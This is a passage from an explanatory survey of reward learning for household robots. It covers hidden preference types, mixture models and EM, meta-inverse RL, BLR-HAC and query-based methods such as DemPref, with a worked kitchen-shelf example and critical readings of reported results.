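| Method | Types found | Loss on known demonstrations | Loss on a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration fitted alone | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
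| EM, at most 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Number of types left open | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

EM did worst when K matched the true number of types. It got stuck at local optima, often finding only two types when there were three kinds of driver, and a higher K made this less likely. Both versions of EM did worse than ignoring the other drivers, so grouping people badly can be worse than not grouping them. Better starting guesses can reduce the problem. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first groups the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from those groups. In the kitchen, this would separate the two kinds of people immediately.

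Choi and Kim also used twelve recordings of four players with different styles in the video game *Mario Bros*. Their method mistakenly grouped one coin collector's recording with the expert player's. It also split one player's recordings between two groups, so it found five types instead of four. The learned weights made sense. For example, the coin collectors' group had a weight of 1.00 for collecting a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy. EM mixed up the players more, even after 100 restarts.

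*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses MaxEnt with neural-network rewards and doesn't fix the number of types in advance. It adds a new reward when none of the existing ones explains a demonstration.

### Hidden types in economics

Economists use the term "unobserved heterogeneity" for lasting differences between people that the data don't record. The basic logit model can't represent these differences because, as Rawat and Rust note, it assumes that unobserved influences are independent from one decision to the next. Under that assumption, someone who has used the lower shelf ten times in a row is no more likely than anyone else to use it again. The standard solution is a finite mixture model, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden types and is often fitted with EM.

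*Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) applies this to household purchases of cola, with up to ten hidden types in each of three income groups. A pooled model, which ignores these types, underestimated the response of purchases to a product's own price by up to about 85%, and the payment needed to compensate households for a soft drink tax by up to about 90%. A government that used the pooled model could badly misjudge how the tax would affect sales and how much it would hurt buyers.

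A pooled model can also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating how much behaviour will change. If the lower shelf became slightly more awkward to use for both people in the kitchen, the pooled model would predict almost four times the true fall in its use. This happens because the model treats both people as nearly undecided between the shelves, when each has a firm favourite.

### Someone who fits no type

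Suppose the robot's model includes only the two kitchen types, and the robot meets someone with weights of (−2, −2), who likes to leave cups on the counter to dry. Both types leave a cup on the counter 12% of the time, so a cup there doesn't favour either type. After ten such cups, the model still assigns the types equal probability and gives the counter only a 12% chance for the next cup.

The robot can also misjudge someone who likes both shelves, with weights of (2, 2). Each cup on the lower shelf multiplies the odds of the first type by 55, and each cup on the upper shelf divides them by 55. After any odd number of cups on the shelves, the robot is at least 98% sure that this person dislikes one of them. The pooled fit would have predicted this person's choices better, since its probabilities of 44%, 44% and 12% are close to the true 47%, 47% and 6%.

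Choi and Kim's method can recognise a newcomer of this sort, which a robot with a fixed list of types cannot do. To save computation, they represent all possible new types by the single reward that best fits the newcomer's own record. If that reward is (−2, −2) for the person who leaves cups to dry, the probability of a new type rises from 5% to 25% after one cup on the counter, 69% after two and 94% after three. This shortcut somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because it uses the same cups to fit the new weights and to test them.

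A person may also switch between types. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes people who sort onions on a conveyor. Sometimes they pick up an onion and inspect it, and sometimes they roll several over, which is faster but less accurate. A method that groups demonstrations instead of people can represent this if each demonstration is long enough to show which technique the person is using.

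### A population with no clusters

People's preferences may also vary smoothly, without forming groups. Suppose each person has weights of (t, −t), with t spread evenly between −2 and 2. If each person has put away enough cups to show which shelf they prefer, the two best-fitting types have weights of about (0.99, −0.70) and (−0.70, 0.99). Each type still pools people with different weights, so it has a version of the original fault and understates how much its members dislike the other shelf.

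These types are useful even though no real groups exist. The choice between the shelves depends only on whether t is positive, which the type indicates. But the robot can choose wrongly when it has to weigh the shelf against something else. If reaching the lower shelf means disturbing someone, which lowers the reward by 0.5, the first type's weight of 0.99 makes it seem worth doing. But a quarter of that type's members have a t below 0.5 and would rather leave the cup out.

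*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both kinds of population. In its model, the groups in a society share a measure of how well behaviour serves each value, such as safety or comfort, but weigh those values differently. A form of EM assigns each agent to exactly one group. The method learns from agents' comparisons of pairs of behaviours rather than from demonstrations, and all the agents were simulated.

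In a firefighting task, 15 agents shared five sets of weights. The method found four groups in 80% of runs and five in the rest, and the groups' weights predicted 97% of the agents' comparisons in the test data. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights, spread over the possible trade-offs between reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The method found only four to six groups, although it could have used 15, and it predicted 91% of comparisons. A few types can therefore summarise a varied population fairly well. Grouping doesn't explain all of the 9% error, because the method also learned the shared measure of comfort rather poorly.

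The groups were also not sharply distinct, and it would be a mistake to treat them as separate communities with their own values. In the driving task, the two most similar groups disagreed on only about 4% of comparisons on average. In a related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that even one agent's weights are hard to learn in route choice, because the values are correlated.

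More types give a finer description, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of features. If each weight can range from −2 to 2, and everyone's weights should be within 0.5 of their type's, the robot needs four values for each weight. That makes 16 types for two features and over a million for ten. Newman and colleagues see the same difficulty in data collection, because personal preferences are so numerous and diverse that a training set is unlikely to cover them all.

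## Starting from a population and adapting to one person

Data from other people can help the robot even if none of them has exactly the same preferences as the newcomer. The robot can use the data to choose its starting weights, then revise them as it watches the newcomer.

### After the first cup

Suppose the newcomer has weights of (2, −2), so they like the lower shelf and would rather leave a cup on the counter than put it on the upper one. Their first cup goes on the lower shelf. The robot takes one gradient step of size 1, either from zero or from the pooled weights of (1.33, 1.33):

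| | Weights | Lower shelf | Upper shelf | Counter | Upper shelf if the lower one is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that started from zero | (0.67, −0.33) | 53% | 20% | 27% | 42% |
| Robot that started from the pooled weights | (1.88, 0.88) | 66% | 24% | 10% | 71% |
| The newcomer | (2, −2) | 87% | 2% | 12% | 12% |

The pooled start is better at predicting where the next cup will go, because its weights already reflect that people here seldom leave cups out. It is worse at predicting the newcomer's second choice. The upper shelf's weight is still +0.88, so once the lower shelf is full, the robot would put cups on the upper shelf, the newcomer's least favourite place. If the newcomer put every cup on the lower shelf, that weight would turn negative only after the eleventh cup.

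Starting from zero gives the upper shelf's weight the right sign at once, but only because the counter has no weight of its own. The robot would draw the same conclusion about someone with weights of (2, 1), who likes both shelves.

People here who like one shelf dislike the other. This is the most helpful fact in the data, but neither start uses it. A mixture of two types does, and after the same cup it predicts the lower shelf 85% of the time. However, the designer has to assume that the population consists of types. A neural network could instead learn from the data how people's first few choices relate to their later ones.

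### A network that supplies the starting weights

Newman and colleagues use a network in this way in BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human-Agent Collaboration). In their task, a simulated person and a robot put away household objects. The person picks up an object and the robot puts it in one of L places, each of which holds a single object. If the robot chooses the wrong place, the person moves the object to the right one.

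The reward has one weight for each pairing of an object with a place, so θ is a table with a row for each of the O objects and a column for each of the L places. The robot puts each object in the place with the highest weight in its row. Five objects and five places require 25 weights, and 25 objects and 25 places require 625.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, produces the first version of this table. It takes a record of up to 50 of the person's earlier steps and outputs all of θ. Newman and colleagues train it to predict where the person wants each object, without training it on the true weights. Its predictions are made through θ, so it has to learn to produce weights that lead to accurate predictions.

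From then on, the robot changes the table itself. If it puts object o in place r and the person moves it to place c, the update is

θ(o, c) ← θ(o, c) + α

θ(o, r) ← θ(o, r) − α

This is the correction rule from physical pushes, applied to places. If the robot chose correctly, c and r are the same and the two changes cancel.

For the two kitchen types, a perfectly trained network would output the pooled weights, (1.33, 1.33), before the newcomer had done anything. After the newcomer put one cup on the lower shelf, the network would output (1.98, −1.32), which gives that shelf a probability of 85%. A gradient step adjusts the weights using only the evidence from the latest cup, whereas the network also uses what it has learned from other people about the preferences such a placement usually indicates.

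Newman and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated people for training, with weights that varied randomly around four centres. They give the number of episodes per person as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another, so each training set contained either a million episodes or 100,000. They used another 100 simulated people to tune the models and 100 more to test them, with 20 episodes each.

They compared four kinds of network, each in two versions. One version predicted through θ, while the other predicted the place directly, with an extra nonlinear layer at the end. The table shows how often each put an object in the right place before any online updates:

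| Network | 5 objects, direct | 5 objects, through θ | 10 objects, direct | 10 objects, through θ | 25 objects, direct | 25 objects, through θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear | 41.3% | 66.5% | 21.5% | 51.8% | 9.6% | 28.9% |
| Deep linear | 42.5% | 68.0% | 19.9% | 50.4% | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 60.5% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 12.0% | 35.8% |
| Transformer | 72.9% | 77.1% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 16.0% | 41.2% |

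Newman and colleagues call these results zero-shot, by which they mean that the robot has not updated any weights. It may still have seen the person before, because the network's input includes that person's earlier steps.

A robot that guessed at random among the free places would be right 45.7%, 29.3% and 15.3% of the time on average. This is higher than the 1/L (20%, 10% and 4%) it would get by picking from all the places, because places fill up during an episode and the last object has only one place left to go. The shallow model that predicts directly does worse than guessing among the free places at every size, and with 25 objects even the direct transformer barely does better. Every network that predicts through θ clearly beats guessing, although with 25 objects the best of them is still wrong more often than right.

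### What the accuracy figures support

Newman and colleagues take the table as support for a large nonlinear network, but predicting through θ seems to matter at least as much. Predicting through θ adds 25, 30 and 19 percentage points to the shallow model at the three sizes, and replacing that model with a transformer then adds only 11, 16 and 12. If the transformer comes first, it adds 32 and 39 points at the two smaller sizes, more than θ does for the shallow model. With 25 objects, however, the transformer adds only 6 points, and predicting through θ then adds another 25.

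The simulation favours this design because the simulated people choose by looking up a weight for each object and place, which is the same structure the network outputs. Real people may not choose that way. Newman and colleagues give the example of someone who loads large dishes before small ones to fit more in, and a table of objects and places can't express that order. No real people took part, so the accuracy figures measure how well the network recovers preferences of the assumed form, not whether people have such preferences.

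The table also limits what the robot can learn from a correction. Each object has its own row, so moving a blue cup to the bottom shelf doesn't change the weights for a blue plate. In an example from Newman and colleagues, the robot learns from one correction that a person wants blue objects on the bottom shelf. In the version they tested, only the network could generalize from one blue object to another, not the online update.

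### Adapting to a fixed preference and to a sudden change

Newman and colleagues then let the robot update over 20 episodes with each test person. They compared BLR-HAC with a linear model that started from scratch and with a transformer that took five gradient steps on all its weights between episodes. BLR-HAC started at about the transformer's accuracy and stayed close to it. With 25 objects, the linear model had still not caught up after 20 episodes.

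BLR-HAC needs about 2 × O × L operations per update, which is 50 for the smallest task and 1,250 for the largest. The transformer needs about 400 million. But an ordinary laptop can do 400 million operations in a fraction of a second, so the saving would matter more with a much larger network or a very weak onboard computer.

The linear updates used a step size of 10, so one correction changes the difference between two places by 20. That is probably enough to reverse almost any starting preference. This suits simulated people whose preferences for each object stay the same. Someone who uses both shelves for the same cup would make the robot switch back and forth, as they would with the rule for pushes.

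In another test, the person's preferences changed to a different random set after ten episodes, without the robot being told. Accuracy fell for every method, but BLR-HAC's fell least at all three sizes. With 5 or 10 objects, it then performed about as well as the transformer. With 25 objects, it recovered more slowly than the transformer and improved only about as fast as the linear model that had started from scratch. Newman and colleagues think the transformer makes better use of the larger amount of data in that task. The separate rows probably matter too, since BLR-HAC has to relearn each object's place independently, while the transformer can use the relationships it has learned between preferences.

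### Choosing a start that adapts well

A pooled fit chooses the weights that predict best before the robot has seen the newcomer. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the start that gives the best results after adaptation. They choose θ₀ to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(test)( θ₀ − α ∇Lᵢ(train)(θ₀) )

For each training task i, the algorithm takes a gradient step from the starting point θ₀ on a few demonstrations and measures the loss on other demonstrations of the same task. It then adjusts θ₀ to reduce that loss. This applies model-agnostic meta-learning, a general method for training models that learn quickly. It takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to work out how changing θ₀ would alter the result of a whole MaxEnt update.

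In the kitchen example, each person is a task. Suppose the algorithm must predict each person's second cup after seeing their first, and can choose both the starting weights and the step size. The best starting weights that treat both shelves alike are (0.84, 0.84), with a step size of 2.55. Before the first cup, these weights predict slightly worse than the pooled weights. After one cup on the lower shelf, they become (2.34, −0.21), which give that shelf a probability of 85% and correctly make the upper shelf's weight negative.

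With the step size fixed at 1, the best start is (1.23, 1.23), close to the pooled weights, so most of the gain here comes from learning the step size. The large step is less useful later. If the newcomer leaves their second cup on the counter, as they do 12% of the time, the prediction for the lower shelf falls from 85% to 41%.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on 1,413 tasks in simulated homes, where an agent had to go to an object or carry one to another room. The reward was a neural network that took images as input. After five demonstrations of a new task in a familiar house, the success rates were:

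| Start | Going to an object or room | Carrying an object |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned, before adaptation | 35.3% | 6.0% |
| Meta-learned | 90.7% | 52.3% |
| Random | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| Pooled | 83.7% | 37.3% |

The pooled start did worse than a random one, so data from other tasks can hurt if the learner uses them to find a compromise between tasks. Xu and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 77.3% for their meta-learned start, against 65.4% for the random start and 60.8% for the pooled one. The 77.3% doesn't fit the rates in the table. The other two totals weight the two kinds of task about equally, and the same weighting would give the meta-learned start a total of roughly 72%.

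The advantage also shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch caught up once it had 20 demonstrations. Once a person has put away 20 cups, a carefully chosen starting point may therefore help little, although these experiments varied the tasks rather than the preferences of real people.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) removes the need for training demonstrations to be grouped by task. One network compresses a demonstration into a short list of numbers, m, and another computes the reward from the state, the action and m. For a new task, the first network estimates m from a single demonstration, without changing any weights. To keep the reward dependent on m, training also favours rewards that produce behaviour from which m can be inferred.

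In Yu and colleagues' maze experiments, inferring a reward helped when the maze changed after the demonstration. The agent saw one demonstration of how to reach a new goal. If the maze stayed the same, copying the behaviour worked about as well as learning the reward. When they moved a barrier to the other side after the demonstration, agents that copied kept heading the old way and scored about −29, while an agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0. The demonstrator scored −5.4. A version without m learned what Yu and colleagues describe as an average reward across tasks, and scored −29.1.

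### Features that many people share

People with different preferences may still care about the same features of a task. If the robot already has features for height above the table and distance from the laptop, it only has to learn how much each one matters to a new person.

In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the robot learns such features by showing people three movements and asking which two are most alike. A network converts each movement into a short list of numbers. Training moves the lists for the similar pair closer together and pushes the third away, until the third is further from each of them than they are from each other by a set margin. The answers don't depend on which movement a person prefers, so the robot can combine answers from people with different tastes.

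The robot then freezes the network and learns each person's reward from comparisons between pairs of movements. This reward is another small neural network, so the personal part is larger than a list of weights. In simulation, the shared features worked better than features learned from simulated people's preferences, but only with enough data. For a robot arm whose movements took 2,037 numbers to describe, 100 similarity questions didn't help, and the method needed several hundred. Features learned from preferences were often worse than those from an untrained network, perhaps because they reflected coincidences in the training preferences.

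Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions each. The learned features predicted the arm's height and its distance from the laptop with half the error of an untrained network. They also gave more accurate personal rewards (p = 0.02). To test the features on a newcomer, Bobu and colleagues left out each person's similarity answers in turn. The accuracy for that person was almost the same, which is good evidence that features learned from some people can serve others. However, the gain over the untrained network was much smaller than in simulation, and participants answered according to preferences the researchers had assigned them.

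A feature can matter more in some situations than in others. Few people mind a robot arm passing over a cold stove, but most would mind if the stove were hot. With fixed features, the robot would have to learn new weights each time the stove changed. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weights fixed and let the situation change the features:

R(s) = θ · φ′(φ(s), s)

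Here φ′ takes the original feature and the whole state, and returns an adjusted value. When the stove is off, a well-trained φ′ returns the same value at every distance. To learn φ′, the robot shows two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature. It then freezes φ′ and learns only θ for each new set of preferences. With three features, only three weights are specific to the person.

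Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They used 100 answers to adjust one feature or 300 to adjust three, then learned θ from comparisons between states. With only 5 to 10 comparisons per set of preferences, the method was up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative, which learned shared features from several simulated people's preferences. As with BLR-HAC, the simulated people's true rewards had the form the model assumes, in this case a weighted sum of adjusted features.

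Real people took part only in teaching φ′. Twelve participants answered 100 questions about each of two features, and rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. The ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. The participants disagreed about the features. Six had roughly the same view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five each had their own version. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues conclude that shared data may be a useful start but can't replace learning from the individual. Their results also suggest that a robot may sometimes need to personalise the features as well as the weights.

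### A few rewards for many people

A company that sells robots may not want each one to behave differently. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices. The maker has to validate the software and analyse its risks, which is hard to do for every customer's personal version. The paper's method, PREC, therefore learns a small number of rewards, K, and assigns each user to one.

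PREC first trains a network on movements from all users to predict how the state changes after each action. This step uses no preference labels, so errors in those labels can't affect it. PREC then freezes the network, adds K small reward models and fits them with a form of EM that assigns each user to a single model. Each model also learns a little from users assigned to other models, so that a model with few users doesn't overfit.

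The tests used 30 scripted users in four simulated walking and running tasks. Each user had three weights for qualities such as steady posture or a regular gait, and labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. PREC with three or five rewards served users better on average than either a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user. The same held for the worst-off 30% of users, and largely held for all users when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

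This shows that full personalisation can fail when each person provides little data. However, the individual rewards were neural networks, and 50 labels are very few for training one. Three weights per user would be easier to learn but wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Kim and colleagues also fitted three weights to each user's labels, using the true features, and grouped users by the results. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, this method scored 0.62 with two groups and 0.27 with five. PREC scored 0.64 and 0.54 without access to the true features.

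A robot that only chooses among K rewards can never fit a user better than the closest of them does. It could start from that reward and keep learning, but then the maker would again be responsible for behaviour it hadn't tested. All 30 users also contributed to the training data, so the experiments don't show how many answers PREC would need to match a new user to a reward.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

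After its pooled start, the robot stayed wrong about the upper shelf because the newcomer kept using the lower one. The robot could ask whether the newcomer would rather have a cup on the upper shelf or on the counter. If it treats each answer as a choice between those two places and keeps the step size of 1, two answers of "counter" lower the upper shelf's weight from 0.88 to −0.37. Without asking, the robot would have to see ten more cups put on the lower shelf before that weight fell below zero.

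Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combine the two kinds of evidence in a method called DemPref. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. Instead of one estimate, the robot keeps a probability distribution over θ, and the person's own demonstrations give it its initial shape:

b(θ) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ · Σ Φ(ξ))

P(θ) is the belief before any demonstrations, and the sum is the total of their feature counts. The formula leaves out Z(θ), which MaxEnt would include for each demonstration. In the kitchen, a cup on the lower shelf makes high weights for that shelf more likely but gives no evidence about the upper one. With Z(θ), the same cup would also be evidence against a high weight for the upper shelf, because the person could have used that shelf and didn't. DemPref discards this evidence and relies on questions to make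 up for it.

To choose a question Q, the robot maximises the information it expects from the answer q:

H(q | Q, b) − E[H(q | Q, θ)]

H(q | Q, b) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The other term is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the robot's belief about the weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. Bıyık and colleagues show that an earlier method, which considers only the robot's uncertainty, may offer a choice between two identical movements.

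They also argue that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks anything, because it can then choose better questions. Their proof is sound for the first question. For a series of questions, it also requires that choosing the best question at each step produces the best series overall, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee this.

In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. For the robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the task being hard to demonstrate well. Poor demonstrations make the robot confident in the wrong weights, which it then has to correct using the answers to its questions.

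Fifteen people tried DemPref on a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They compared DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, with learning from five demonstrations alone. Participants thought the robot did the task better with DemPref and preferred to use it (p < 0.05 for both). They did not find it easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each question. Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so the study mainly shows that questions help when demonstrating is hard. Putting away a cup is much easier to demonstrate, so the advantage in a kitchen could be smaller.

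Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, argue against training on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, because the learner may forget what the demonstrations contained. Their method, LEOPARD, learns from both together and outperformed the two-stage approach in tests with computer-generated feedback. The objection applies to neural rewards retrained on preferences alone, but not to DemPref, which multiplies its distribution over θ by the likelihood of each new piece of evidence and so retains the influence of the demonstrations.

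A household robot also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) prepare policies for many possible preferences in advance and keep a probability for each preference. During the task, the robot estimates how much the answer to a question would improve what it does next, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, this method scored higher than two alternatives while asking fewer questions. In the kitchen, a robot using this rule would ask about the upper shelf only when the lower one was full, because until then it would use the lower shelf whatever the answer.
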